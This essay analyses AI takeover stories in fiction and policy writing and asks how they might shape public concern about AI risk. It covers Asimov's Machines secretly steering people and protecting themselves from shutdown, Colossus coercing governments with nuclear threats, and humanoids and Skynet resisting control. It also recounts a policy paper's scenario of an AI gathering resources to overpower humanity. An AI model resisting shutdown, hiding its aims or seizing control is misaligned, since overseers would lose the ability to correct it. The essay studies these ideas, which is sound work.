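# Stories of superintelligent machines taking control of energy, food and cities, and their effect on concern about AI risk

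## What a takeover story is and how it could change what people fear

A takeover story is any account, fictional or not, in which a machine far more capable than people gains lasting control over human civilisation. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces the idea of a thinking machine to the golden attendants in Homer's *Iliad*. It also cites Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and in which machines rise up and destroy their masters. Since then the plot has spread to novels, films, news reports and policy papers, and people who work on AI disagree about whether it warns the public of a real danger or makes people fear a false one.

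*Answer* (1954), by the American writer Fredric Brown, tells such a story in about a page. A man named Dwar Ev solders the last connection in a circuit that joins the computers of ninety-six billion inhabited planets, and throws the switch. His colleague asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, and a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

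Longer takeover stories mostly add detail to the same five steps:

1. A machine surpasses people. Brown gets there by pooling all the computers there are.
2. The machine gains control of the systems people live by, or people give it that control. Dwar Ev connects it to the power of every populated planet himself.
3. Its aims part from theirs.
4. Attempts to stop it fail.
5. The machine rules people, keeps them or kills them. Brown breaks off before this point and leaves readers to imagine it.

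In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Luke Goode (2018) describes the common plot of films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* a little differently: a machine becomes conscious, rebels, and uses the powers its makers gave it against them. Stories often use consciousness to explain the third step, but the plot does not need it. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which covers both real and imagined failures, classes most shows about AI failure as similar to *The Terminator*, but notes variations in which a machine imprisons humanity to end conflict. Such a machine may be carrying out its orders in a way nobody wanted, rather than rebelling. AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, which includes both rebelling and following orders too literally.

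The order of the steps can also change. In a takeover by dependence, people let machines run their lives and cannot take back control, so control passes early, while everyone still believes the machines share their aims. In a takeover by force, machines seize control through violence or the threat of it, usually after their aims have diverged from people's. Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), based on a survey of 300 works, pairs each hope for AI with a matching fear, and two of these pairs fit the two plots fairly well. The hope for a life free of work and the fear of becoming redundant fit takeover by dependence, while the hope for power over others and the fear of an uprising fit takeover by force. In Cave and Dihal's view, control mediates between hope and fear. An analysis of film subtitles described in the Royal Society report also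 found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring motif in films about AI.

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. It does not need consciousness, malice or a body, though films tend to add them. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A story can therefore end in existential catastrophe with every character alive, fed and comfortable, if people have permanently lost the power to decide their own future. Immediate harms are those AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and they can also be large.

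### Why energy, food and cities recur

Takeover stories often put a machine in charge of power, food and cities. These make good targets partly because each depends on the others. Farms need fuel, pumped water and fertiliser, which factories make largely from natural gas. The harvest reaches cities by lorry and cold store. Power stations need crews, spare parts and control rooms, and so they need towns. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly's *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001) argues that infrastructures in general depend on one another both physically and through computer networks, so trouble in one spreads to the rest. Its examples include the 1998 failure of a single communications satellite, Galaxy 4.

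Few city dwellers could grow their own wheat or run a substation. According to the United Nations' *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), cities hold 45 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 3.7 billion. That share has more than doubled since 1950. Whoever can cut off these people's food and power can therefore make them obey without fighting them street by street, as besieging armies have long known.

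A real blackout gives some idea of how much of this is true. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), an announcement from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most significant power system event in over two decades. Trains stopped, and in Portugal card payments failed and the state water company asked customers to use less water. ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting, rather than to anyone's plan. Crews had restored both national grids by early the next morning.

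As in the stories, modern life stops without electricity. But ruling people takes more than cutting off their power. The threat works only as long as they can't restore the supply themselves, and the machine needs electricity too. In Brown's story, lightning fuses the machine's switch shut, so no one can turn it off.

### Stories, scenarios and arguments

The plot also appears in nonfiction. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a policy paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI, contains what it labels a hypothetical takeover story. A company's leaders keep using their increasingly powerful AI to advance AI further, although earlier versions of the system designed most of its safeguards. The system gathers resources and influence until it can confidently overpower humanity, then attempts to do so. A pandemic could disrupt infrastructure and weaken the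 government's response. The system could also work on robotics and chip manufacturing so that it can rebuild what it needs afterwards. This is a more careful answer to the electricity problem than Brown's.

A scenario is a dated or step-by-step account of a possible future, which its writers offer as a forecast or a warning rather than as entertainment. Novelists and screenwriters instead choose events that will hold an audience. The Royal Society report points out that storytelling favours conflict, since a perfect world in which nothing goes wrong is dull to read about. The number of films in which machines turn on people therefore doesn't show how likely that is to happen.

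An argument, by contrast, consists of premises and a conclusion, and needs no characters or dates. One familiar argument starts from instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other aim. Gaining resources and staying switched on are two examples. The conclusion is that a superintelligence with misaligned aims would gather resources and resist anyone who tried to stop it. A critic can challenge this argument by denying a premise, for instance that such a machine would pursue its aims single-mindedly, but can't refute a story like *Answer*.

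A scenario borrows from both forms, and it is easy to misjudge. Each added detail makes the account easier to picture and also less likely to come true exactly as told. The chance of the whole five-step plot is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where P(2 | 1) means the chance of the second step given that the first has happened, and so on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The whole then has a chance of 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or about 33 per cent, and a reader who found each step convincing might well have guessed higher.

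People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because one story about it seems far-fetched. *AI Emergency Preparedness* stresses how uncertain the form of any takeover is and lists other routes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or systems that slowly acquire vast resources through ordinary use in the economy. The chance of a takeover is the chance that at least one route succeeds, which can be much higher than the chance of any particular scenario.

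### Five things "concern" can mean

These stories could make people more concerned in several ways. People may come to believe that a takeover is possible, that it is likely, or that it would be severe. They may also think about it more often, or support action against it. One of these can change without the others. After seeing a film, a viewer may accept that a machine could in principle seize a power grid, but change in no other way. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at one in a hundred may still want a treaty, because that is a high chance of losing everyone. Someone else may think catastrophe is likely but support no action, because they believe nobody can prevent it. Many people may also hold a gloomy opinion that they don't think about until a pollster asks them.

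What a survey measures then depends heavily on the question. Answers to "Could AI threaten civilisation?" show whether people think a threat is possible, while answers to "How worried are you?" mix likelihood, severity and mood in unknown proportions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, was more careful. It measured perceived risk, confidence and the priority people gave to reducing the risk, each before and after the event. Confidence is a useful addition to the five, since a talk or a film might make people surer of their estimate without changing it.

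### Four ways a story might work

People who doubt the danger sometimes attribute the fear to stories. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, records two speakers who argue that a century of robot-takeover fiction and differing cultural exposure have taught people to see takeover as a logical progression. They conclude that public fear is cultural conditioning rather than rational assessment. Even if fiction did teach people this fear, the conclusion is weak, because a fear picked up from a film can still be correct. Whether fiction did so depends on how stories affect people, and four theories from media research and psychology bear on that question.

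Framing means presenting a subject so that some features stand out more than others. It can work without changing anyone's estimates. The Royal Society report gives climate change as an example, where a technological framing draws attention to remedies such as geoengineering and an environmental framing draws it to politics, economics and behaviour. Goode finds that mainstream science fiction frames technology as either serving people or enslaving them. If takeover stories work by framing, they should mainly affect which remedies people want. People who picture AI as a would-be ruler may ask for off-switches and containment, while people who picture it as a faulty product would ask for testing and compensation. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that narratives of AI risk also constrain what governments decide and do.

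Framing is also one basis for the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms. The Royal Society report gives a version of it, warning that too much emphasis on implausible AI could overshadow problems such as bias and the loss of privacy. But the hypothesis also depends on people having a limited amount of concern. A frightening film might just as well make its audience warier of AI in general.

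Cultivation is slower. George Gerbner and Larry Gross, writing about television in 1976, proposed that long exposure to media makes people see the world as the media portray it. If so, a single film should have very little effect, and heavy viewers should hold beliefs closer to whatever the media keep repeating than light viewers do. In *Optimus Primed* (2020), Jaime Banks applies the theory to robots and notes that media should matter most to people with no direct experience of them. Someone who has watched many silver, human-shaped robots behave violently may expect a harmless one to attack. The role of direct experience suggests that the stories should lose some influence as people get used to everyday AI, though perhaps not over beliefs about superintelligence, which nobody has experienced. The mix of stories also matters, because friendly robots such as Wall-E encourage different expectations.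 But the theory can't be taken for granted. In Banks's survey of 410 US residents, the robot characters people recalled had little association with their ideas of what a robot is.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which is thought to make the story's message more persuasive, partly because absorbed readers stop arguing back. One story could be enough to persuade a reader, since the effect should depend on how absorbed the reader was, and much less on how many similar stories they had read or whether the publisher sold it as a novel or a forecast. The theory also predicts that a scenario with characters and events will persuade more readers than the same claims set out as premises, even though the added events make the scenario less likely to come true.

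The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember a real takeover by a superintelligence, so people may rely on films they remember instead. If they do, anything that reminds them of takeover should raise their estimates of its likelihood, most of all just after a film or a news report, and the effect should fade. Their estimates should also rise more for the kinds of takeover that films show. Someone thinking of *The Terminator* may overestimate the risk from an army of robots and underestimate the risk of a slow drift into dependence on machines.

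Availability and cultivation overlap and are easy to confuse. Cultivation is the lasting effect of years of viewing, while availability is a shortcut people take at the moment of judging. Banks describes how repeated images can become permanently easy to recall, and easier still for a short time after a cue. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher could remind half a group of a film just before asking everyone for the odds of a takeover. Availability predicts that the reminded half will give higher odds. Cultivation alone predicts only that heavy viewers will give higher odds than light viewers, whether or not they were reminded.

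### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of films and articles can establish how common the takeover plot is, but not whether it influenced anyone. Surveys can show that people who watch more of these films worry more about AI, though worried people may also seek the films out. Interviews can show how people reason and which films they mention, but they usually involve few people, and people can misjudge where their opinions came from. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see the story can show that it changed their answers, but it often measures those answers minutes later, which is a poor test of a theory about decades of television. A before-and-after survey like the one at Harvard can record a shift in views, but the people surveyed there had chosen to attend the talk. A speech or memo may prove that a government official had a film in mind, but seldom that the official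 would have acted differently without it.

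## Stories in which people hand over control

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, writers described people coming to depend on machines and giving them control without a war. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. Butler later expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. E. M. Forster set *The Machine Stops* (1909) in underground cities where one vast Machine supplies everybody's air, food and company. Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947) begins when robots from another planet open a shop in a small town. In Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four computers plan the world's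 economy.

### Asimov's deliberate shortages

Asimov divides the world into four Regions. Each has a Machine, a computer that works out what the Region should produce, where, and with how many workers. The Machines only advise, but managers nearly always follow the advice, so in practice the Machines run farming, mining, steelmaking and large construction projects. Engineers built them in about ten stages, using each artificial brain to design a more complicated one, and nobody can now check their calculations. People accept the arrangement because it has ended unemployment and waste, and with them the economic rivalry that used to lead to war.

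Then small things go wrong. The steel industry makes 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain produce too little, and a plant in Tientsin that grows food without soil lays off workers. These problems hurt few people, but the Machines shouldn't make mistakes at all. When people ask them what happened, they answer only that the matter admits of no explanation.

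Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, tours the Regions and notices that several of the managers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines. He suspects that members are ignoring the Machines' instructions to make the Machines look unreliable, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

Susan Calvin, an expert on the psychology of robots, tells him that this kind of sabotage could not succeed. Whenever a manager disobeys, the Machine receives the result as data and learns how that manager tends to disobey. If it wants a mill to make 900 tons of steel and knows that the manager always cuts the recommended figure by a tenth, it recommends 1,000 tons, and he makes 900. If the Machines can correct for disobedience in this way, they chose to allow any failures that remain.

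Calvin finds the reason in Asimov's rules for robots. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing Asimov with Williamson, lists them. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless that would break the first rule, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Calvin reasons that a Machine planning for everyone must apply the first rule to humanity as a whole. Because the Machines keep humanity from poverty and war, destroying them would harm humanity, so they must protect themselves. A machine can therefore arrive at a familiar instrumental goal, staying switched on, out of concern for people.

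By her account, the Machines arrange each failure to move an opponent out of the way. The manager in Tientsin loses his factory and finds other work. The canal's chief engineer loses his post, a mining company loses control of Almadén, and the directors of the steel industry are losing control of it. The Machines do no more harm than necessary, and they keep quiet about it because the truth would hurt people's pride.

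Asimov never confirms that Calvin is right. Members of the Society would turn up near the failures whether they caused them, as Byerley suspects, or were the targets, as Calvin argues. Calvin's case against sabotage depends on her claim that a Machine can predict disobedience almost perfectly. If it can't, sabotage explains the facts just as well. Her theory is also very hard to test, since any surplus or shortage could be part of a plan that the Machines won't reveal. If a Machine broke down, people who believed Calvin would go on trusting it.

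Byerley is also an odd defender of human government, because he may be a robot. In Asimov's earlier story *Evidence* (1946), his political opponents accuse him of being one in disguise, and Calvin comes to suspect they are right.

### Cheap food and free trials

Asimov's readers meet the Machines after the handover is complete, but Butler was more interested in why people would agree to it. In *Erewhon* a traveller translates *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that has persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their own inventions. Its author fears how fast machines are improving, rather than any machine that already exists, because animals and plants have never changed so fast and he doesn't expect people to improve comparably. He also doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

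In the chapters headed *The Machines*, Butler lists the people who already work to feed coal-powered machines: miners, stokers, coal merchants, and the crews of the trains and ships that carry the fuel. They do this because people who neglect machinery lose out to competitors who use it, not because any engine forced them. "They serve that they may rule," he writes of the machines. He also describes people who are content with this. They expect most of mankind to accept any arrangement that provides "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", and they think the change will be too gradual to give anyone's pride a sudden shock.

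Forster shows what such a bargain might look like generations later. Vashti lives in a small six-sided room with an armchair, a reading desk and many buttons. The buttons bring her food, clothing, music and a hot bath, and connect her to several thousand acquaintances whom she almost never meets. People once travelled to get what they wanted, but now the Machine brings it to them. The Machine also makes the air and light and assigns people their rooms. Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth because the Machine put him there.

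Forster's story fits the definition of a takeover story less well than the other three, because nothing in it shows that the Machine is cleverer than people, only larger and more complex. It may be more realistic in one respect, since people can come to depend completely on a system that has no mind, such as a power grid.

Williamson presents the handover as a sales campaign. A single brain on the planet Wing IV controls his robots, the humanoids, which see, hear and remember better than people do. They offer every household a free trial. Their booklet shows a woman working at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, then relaxing while a humanoid does each job for her. Customers who want to keep the service sign over their property.

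Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, first sees the humanoids on his way home from work. By the following evening, one has replaced the clerk at the drugstore, and a trucking company has handed itself over to them. One of his salesmen has quit because his new humanoid told him he needn't work any more. The bank won't lend to Underhill again. When he runs a stop light, a humanoid working with the police pulls him over and politely explains that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Another humanoid has already told him that he really has no choice. He can refuse to sign his business over, but it can't survive without staff, customers and a bank, and he can't make them refuse too.

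The contented people in *Erewhon* think the takeover is at least ten thousand years away, while in Williamson's town it is well under way in two days. But in both stories, each person has a good reason to accept the machines, and nobody can stop everyone else from accepting them.

### When it becomes too late

Butler ended his 1863 letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. If people reply that this is impossible, he wrote, then "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

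*Erewhon* gives a reason why people might be unable to give up machines. Steam power has let the population grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. In the treatise's thought experiment, people lose every tool and garment, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, and die out within six weeks. This dependence alone doesn't put the machines in charge. As the letter acknowledges, the machines of 1863 needed people just as badly, because only people could fuel, repair and build them. Power would shift to the machines if they learned to maintain and reproduce themselves while people still couldn't live without them.

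The Erewhonians do escape, by banning everything invented in the previous 271 years and forbidding new inventions. They first argue for years over where to draw the line, largely because of a type of mangle that washerwomen use to press laundry. In the chapter *The Colleges of Unreason*, Butler writes that a civil war followed and was said to have halved the population. The side that opposed machines won partly by using every known improvement in weapons and inventing more. A country that gives up its machines before its enemies do may not survive, which makes Butler's remedy very hard to carry out even for people who accept it.

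In Forster's story, people lose one ability after another, and he gives no date after which escape is impossible. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be unhappy in a small room. Airship passengers are so unused to physical effort that when one drops a book, he feels his muscles to see how they failed him, and nobody picks the book up. Later the authorities abolish the breathing masks people need to visit the surface, and nearly everyone accepts this quietly.

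The worst loss in Forster's story is that nobody understands how the whole Machine works any more. Each person knows only their own small duty in it. When things begin to fail, Vashti complains to the committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, and the committee eventually admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. The Machine then stops, the air and light fail, and the people who depend on it die, leaving only those who live on the surface to rebuild.

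In Williamson's story, it is already too late to stop the humanoids when the town first hears of them. Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, invented them to end war. He protected their central brain against human tampering, and now he can't change it either. The brain is 109 light years away and controls humanoids on many other worlds. In Asimov's story, people could still smash the Machines, but the Machines are already removing anyone likely to try.

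Williamson's and Asimov's plots rely on machines that guard their own position. In Butler's and Forster's stories, people depend on machines mainly because of large populations, lost skills and ordinary competition, so these stories are closer forerunners of what AI researchers now call gradual disempowerment. The mathematician Alan Turing had Butler's *Erewhon* in mind when he predicted that machines would take control.

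### What happens to people who object

Kuno, Vashti's son, builds up his muscles, which is forbidden, and climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. Long white worms belonging to the Mending Apparatus drag him back. The Central Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means being put out on the surface, where everyone believes the air will kill him. Bones from a past rebellion lie around the exits as a warning. Kuno finds the air painful but sees a woman living in it, so the authorities' power depends partly on a false belief. Much of the pressure on him comes from people like his mother, who is shocked less by his trip to the surface than by his finding his own way there.

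The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist to remove their desire to do so, but never punish anyone. Sledge, with Underhill's help, tries to destroy the central brain from the apartment over Underhill's garage, and fails. After surgery, Sledge is cheerful and thinks he only imagined inventing the humanoids. Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy, because unhappiness might lead to the same operation. With nothing left to do, he folds his hands. Galaxy Press, a publisher of old science fiction, interprets this gesture as a sign that resistance is futile.

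Asimov's objectors only lose their jobs. Of all these works, *Erewhon* has the cruellest treatment of opponents, and people are responsible for it. The enemies of machinery win the civil war and then wipe out everyone who had defended the machines.

### What the machines want

When the treatise claims that machines serve in order to rule, it describes something like natural selection, in which people copy the machines that serve them well and scrap the rest. The machines don't have to want anything in the ordinary sense. Butler also gave readers a reason not to take the argument as his forecast. In a preface to the second edition, he denied some reviewers' suggestion that he was making fun of Charles Darwin, and hinted that his real target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another, unnamed book. He also included a reply by a second Erewhonian author, who regards machines as extra limbs,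 so that a spade lengthens the arm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. On this view, machines can no more take over from people than legs can. The analogy between engines and animals may well be partly a joke, but the point about steam and food doesn't depend on it.

Forster's Machine also has no evident aim. Kuno tells his mother that it now moves towards a goal that isn't theirs, and that it would let people die if it could run without them, but he is guessing. For most of the story human officials make and announce the rules, though they seem to be giving in to a pressure that nobody can trace. Vashti kisses the Machine's instruction book while insisting that she worships nothing. In the end people do worship the Machine, and Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) counts the return of religion among the story's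 main developments.

Williamson's and Asimov's machines are clearly motivated by a duty to protect people. The humanoids' slogan is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and Troynovant argues that it amounts to much the same basic rules as Asimov's. Yet Williamson's world is much more oppressive than Asimov's.

The humanoids and Asimov's Machines differ mainly in whom they protect. The humanoids guard each person separately, and almost anything a person does carries some risk, so they take over the driving, then the work, and eventually nearly every choice. Asimov's Machines look after humanity as a whole. They can leave a man free to drive badly or to join the Society for Humanity, and they interfere only when he threatens something much larger. But he is also less protected, because a rule about humanity lets the Machines harm a few people for the sake of the rest, while the humanoids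 may injure someone only to prevent a greater injury to another person.

In both stories, the machines put protecting people ahead of obeying them. A machine will not obey an order to shut down if it expects people to come to harm without it, and a machine that really protects people will usually expect that. Neither machine has malfunctioned or rebelled. The humanoids follow their rule far more thoroughly than Sledge intended, so they are misaligned even though they mean well. Williamson wrote the story soon after the atomic bombings of Japan. The blog azurecurve, in *The Humanoid Touch*, quotes his worry that things people had invented "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run".

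### Whether a kind ruler is still a loss

Byerley is horrified when Calvin explains what the Machines are doing, because it means that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that mankind never had a say, because its future always depended on the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces that nobody understood. Now the Machines understand those economic forces and manage them for people's benefit, and she thinks this may be wonderful.

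They agree on the facts and disagree about what matters. The Machines keep people safe, fed and at peace better than any human government has, which is enough if a good future requires only those things. If people must also choose their future for it to be good, the Machines have taken away something that safety, food and peace can't replace. Whether Asimov's ending counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether self-government is part of what makes humanity's future good or only a means to it.

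Butler had already set out both positions. In his letter he wrote that people would stand to machines as horses and dogs now stand to people, and would probably be better off tame than wild. In *Erewhon*, contented people hold this opinion and add that slaves are tolerably happy under good masters. The treatise's writer says he has nothing in common with anyone who can argue like that. The idea of his descendants becoming an inferior race disgusts him, as would learning that his remote ancestors weren't human, but he doesn't claim that people would suffer. Readers who had accepted Darwin's theory already believed that about their ancestors and seemed able to live with it, so his disgust is a poor guide to what people could bear.

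A stronger objection, which doesn't require anyone to value freedom for its own sake, is that people who can't overrule a machine can't correct it if it is wrong about what is good for them. Calvin admits that people don't know what would be best for humanity in the long run, which might be a simple farming life or a world of nothing but cities. She believes only the Machines can tell, and she is content to go wherever they lead. But she can't check whether they have chosen well, and if they haven't, nobody will be able to change course.

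Machines that treat people well can also stop doing so. The contented people in *Erewhon* admit that they expect good treatment only while people remain "profitable to the machines", and an engine that could mine its own coal would no longer need miners. In Asimov's and Williamson's stories, the machines have a duty to protect people whether or not people are useful. That is a better safeguard, but it works only if someone worded the duty correctly at the start.

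Defenders of the Machines can fairly reply that human governments also make mistakes they can't undo, and that wars and famines have killed people who had no more say in the matter than Byerley has. Someone who thinks another world war is likely could reasonably prefer the Machines, even with the risk of a permanent error. That choice depends on how the two risks compare, and Asimov makes it easy by having the Machines work almost perfectly. The choice is harder with Williamson's humanoids. They also keep the peace and feed everyone, but they forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, according to Kirkus Reviews' review of *The Humanoids*, the novel he later based on the story. Kirkus found the novel more hopeful than the story.

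Most of the people who live under these rulers say they are happy, but their answers are not reliable evidence that they live well. Vashti has never known anything else, Sledge is happy because the humanoids removed his reasons to be unhappy, and Underhill says he is happy only because he fears what the humanoids will do if he doesn't.

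## Stories in which machines seize control

In the best-known stories of takeover by force, governments and companies first put machines in charge of armies, missiles or factories, usually because it is cheaper or seems safer. Large-scale killing follows in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the 1970 film based on it, the first two *Terminator* films (1984 and 1991), and *The Matrix* (1999) with its animated prequel *The Second Renaissance* (2003). These stories overlap with those about dependence because people hand over important systems in both, and whether they can get them back depends on violence.

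### A workforce with guns

In the English stage version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), a company on a remote island makes living workers, called Robots, from artificial flesh. One Robot costs $150 and replaces two and a half workmen. The company has sent half a million Robots to grow corn in Argentina, and a pound of bread now costs two cents in Europe. Domin, the general manager, promises that within ten years goods will be practically free and nobody will have to work.

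Next, American workmen revolt and smash the Robots, so people give the Robots guns to defend themselves. Governments then buy Robots as soldiers. Ten years into the story, Robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and women have stopped having children, apparently because people have become superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering Robots. Nobody dares propose stopping production altogether, because people find the Robots too convenient.

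When the Robots revolt, they seize the firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships. They do not need to capture farms or factories, since they already do the work there. Taking the telegraphs and ships also keeps people from learning what is happening elsewhere. The managers on the island hear of the revolt from the last steamer to reach them, and then all letters and telegrams stop. About a week later the mail boat arrives exactly on time, so they decide that the revolt has failed and celebrate. The boat carries only leaflets ordering Robots everywhere to kill all of mankind, preserve the factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work.

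Electricity is the managers' last defence. A few people still hold the island's power station, so the managers run a current through the garden railing, and it kills five Robots. It also kills Busman, the business manager, who goes out to buy everyone's lives with half a billion in banknotes and cheques. While a table lamp stays lit, the others know that people still control the station. The lamp then goes out, and the Robots break in almost at once.

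People have a strong bargaining position, because the Robots wear out within about twenty years and can't reproduce, and only the company knows how to make them. Domin plans to escape by sea with the formula and dictate terms, but his wife Helena burned both copies that same morning, hoping to close the factory so that people would have children again. The Robots therefore win, but they will die out unless they can learn to make more. They spare one man, the builder Alquist, because he works with his hands, and order him to rediscover the formula. A year later they have mined a billion tons of coal and run nine million spindles day and night, and they have no room left for what they make. Eight million of them have died. Alquist's only hope is a pair of Robots who have fallen in love.

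Čapek's Robots loosely fit the first step of a takeover story. They are strong, they forget nothing, and their leader Radius has had a library to read, but none of them can work out a formula that a human scientist once found. They win because they outnumber humans and do all the work and most of the fighting.

Before he learns that the revolt has succeeded, Domin also explains how he plans to prevent the next one. Each country will build its own Robots, with their own colour and language, and people will encourage the different kinds to hate one another. In Jones's novel, the American and Soviet computers join forces even though rival countries built them, which is a reason to doubt that Domin's plan would work.

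### Cities as hostages

Colossus is a single computer that controls the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. The President wants it because a machine without emotions should be less likely than a person to start a war by mistake. To protect it from enemies, Charles Forbin and his team put it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and a barrier of radiation around it, so nobody can cut off its electricity or get in to switch it off. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1967 review of the novel, quotes the boast that "no human being can touch Colossus". Before the machine has done anything, its designers have made it very likely that attempts to stop it will fail, which is the fourth step of the plot.

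In the film, Colossus first announces that another system exists. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, and each machine asks for a link to the other. Both governments agree, partly to find out what the other side's machine can do. The computers start with multiplication tables, move on to mathematics that nobody can follow, and then develop a language only they understand. The two machines, built by enemies to fight each other, cooperate almost immediately, forming the kind of alliance Domin hoped to prevent.

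The frightened leaders cut the link. Colossus launches a missile at a Siberian oil field, and Guardian launches one at an air force base in Texas. The leaders restore the link, but only the missile heading for Texas is shot down in time. The other destroys the oil field and a nearby town. The American government tells the public that a test missile went off course, and the Soviet government blames a meteorite. Because of these cover-ups, people across the world don't know that they now live under the machines' power.

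After that, the machines rule by giving orders, and obeying each one does much less harm than refusing would. They threaten to hit Moscow with a missile unless Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, whom they no longer need, and the agents kill him. Forbin has to live under constant surveillance. Colossus tells both governments to aim their missiles at the countries it doesn't yet control, which would give it more hostages. A leader who weighs each demand separately will give in every time, although the demands together amount to surrender. The leaders might have done better to refuse at the start, when they would have lost less, but they couldn't know then how far the demands would go.

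Scalar's *Colossus*, a scholarly essay on the film, says Colossus destroys the Soviet machine. In the film, though, a synthesised voice announces that the two machines have merged.

Colossus still needs people to service its missiles, build its voice, guard Forbin and carry out its executions. Scalar compares the film with *Billion Dollar Brain*, a 1967 thriller in which a computer plans a war, and describes the people in both as extensions of the computer. A threat to kill everyone would be hard to believe from a machine that depends on human labour. Colossus instead punishes on a smaller scale. It can destroy a town, or even a large city, and still have all the workers it needs.

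The same need gives the resistance its only opening. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs private time with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who poses as his mistress and carries his messages. Under the plan, American and Soviet crews will replace the missiles' triggers with fakes during routine maintenance, which should take three years. Colossus's order to retarget the missiles seems to help by giving the crews earlier access. Meanwhile, a group of programmers tries to overload the computer. Colossus has them executed outside their workplace and orders their bodies left there for a day. It later reveals that it has watched the work on the missiles all along and detonates two of them where they stand, killing thousands.

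Colossus offers people a bargain in a worldwide broadcast. TCM's *The Forbin Project* records the choice as "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". Colossus promises to end war, famine, overpopulation and disease if people obey. It says that freedom is an illusion, that people will lose only their pride, and that its rule will be better for them than rule by other people.

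In the film, people keep generating electricity and growing food. Colossus never seizes a power grid or a farm, but it promises more food as a reward. It uses cities mainly as hostages. The largest territory it claims is Crete, where it plans to move half a million people to make room for a larger computer.

Asimov's Machines hide their control to spare people's pride, while Colossus tells people that losing their pride matters little. Colossus is also much more violent, though it could argue that a nuclear war would have killed far more people than it has. The strength of that argument depends on how likely war was without Colossus, and the film gives little idea. Scalar's essay describes the film's Cold War hostilities as inexplicably dormant. If war was unlikely, Colossus killed thousands of people to remove a small danger and replaced it with a much larger one.

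The novel is harsher in some places. Colossus destroys Los Angeles as a punishment, and it wants the Isle of Wight instead of Crete. In both versions it predicts that Forbin will come to love it. The film ends with his answer, "Never!", and the novel adds a doubtful "Never?" According to EBSCO's summary of Jones's trilogy, five years later a group called the Sect worships Colossus, although the machine runs cruel experiments to learn about human emotion. In one, it tests whether an artist will die to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does. Colossus began its rule with missiles but now has willing followers, much as Forster's Machine did.

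### Skynet and the ruined cities

Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, also begins by running America's defences, but it sets out to exterminate people. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells Sarah Connor, a waitress in Los Angeles in 1984, that the military connected Skynet to everything and trusted it to run it all. He says Skynet then decided that everyone was a threat, including the people on its own side, and chose extermination in a microsecond.

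*Terminator 2* explains how the military hands control to Skynet. A company called Cyberdyne makes a new kind of processor, which the military uses to fly stealth bombers without crews. The bombers' perfect record gives the military good reason to trust the company with more. Skynet takes over strategic defence on 4 August 1997, learns very fast, and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet fires at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America, and three billion people die.

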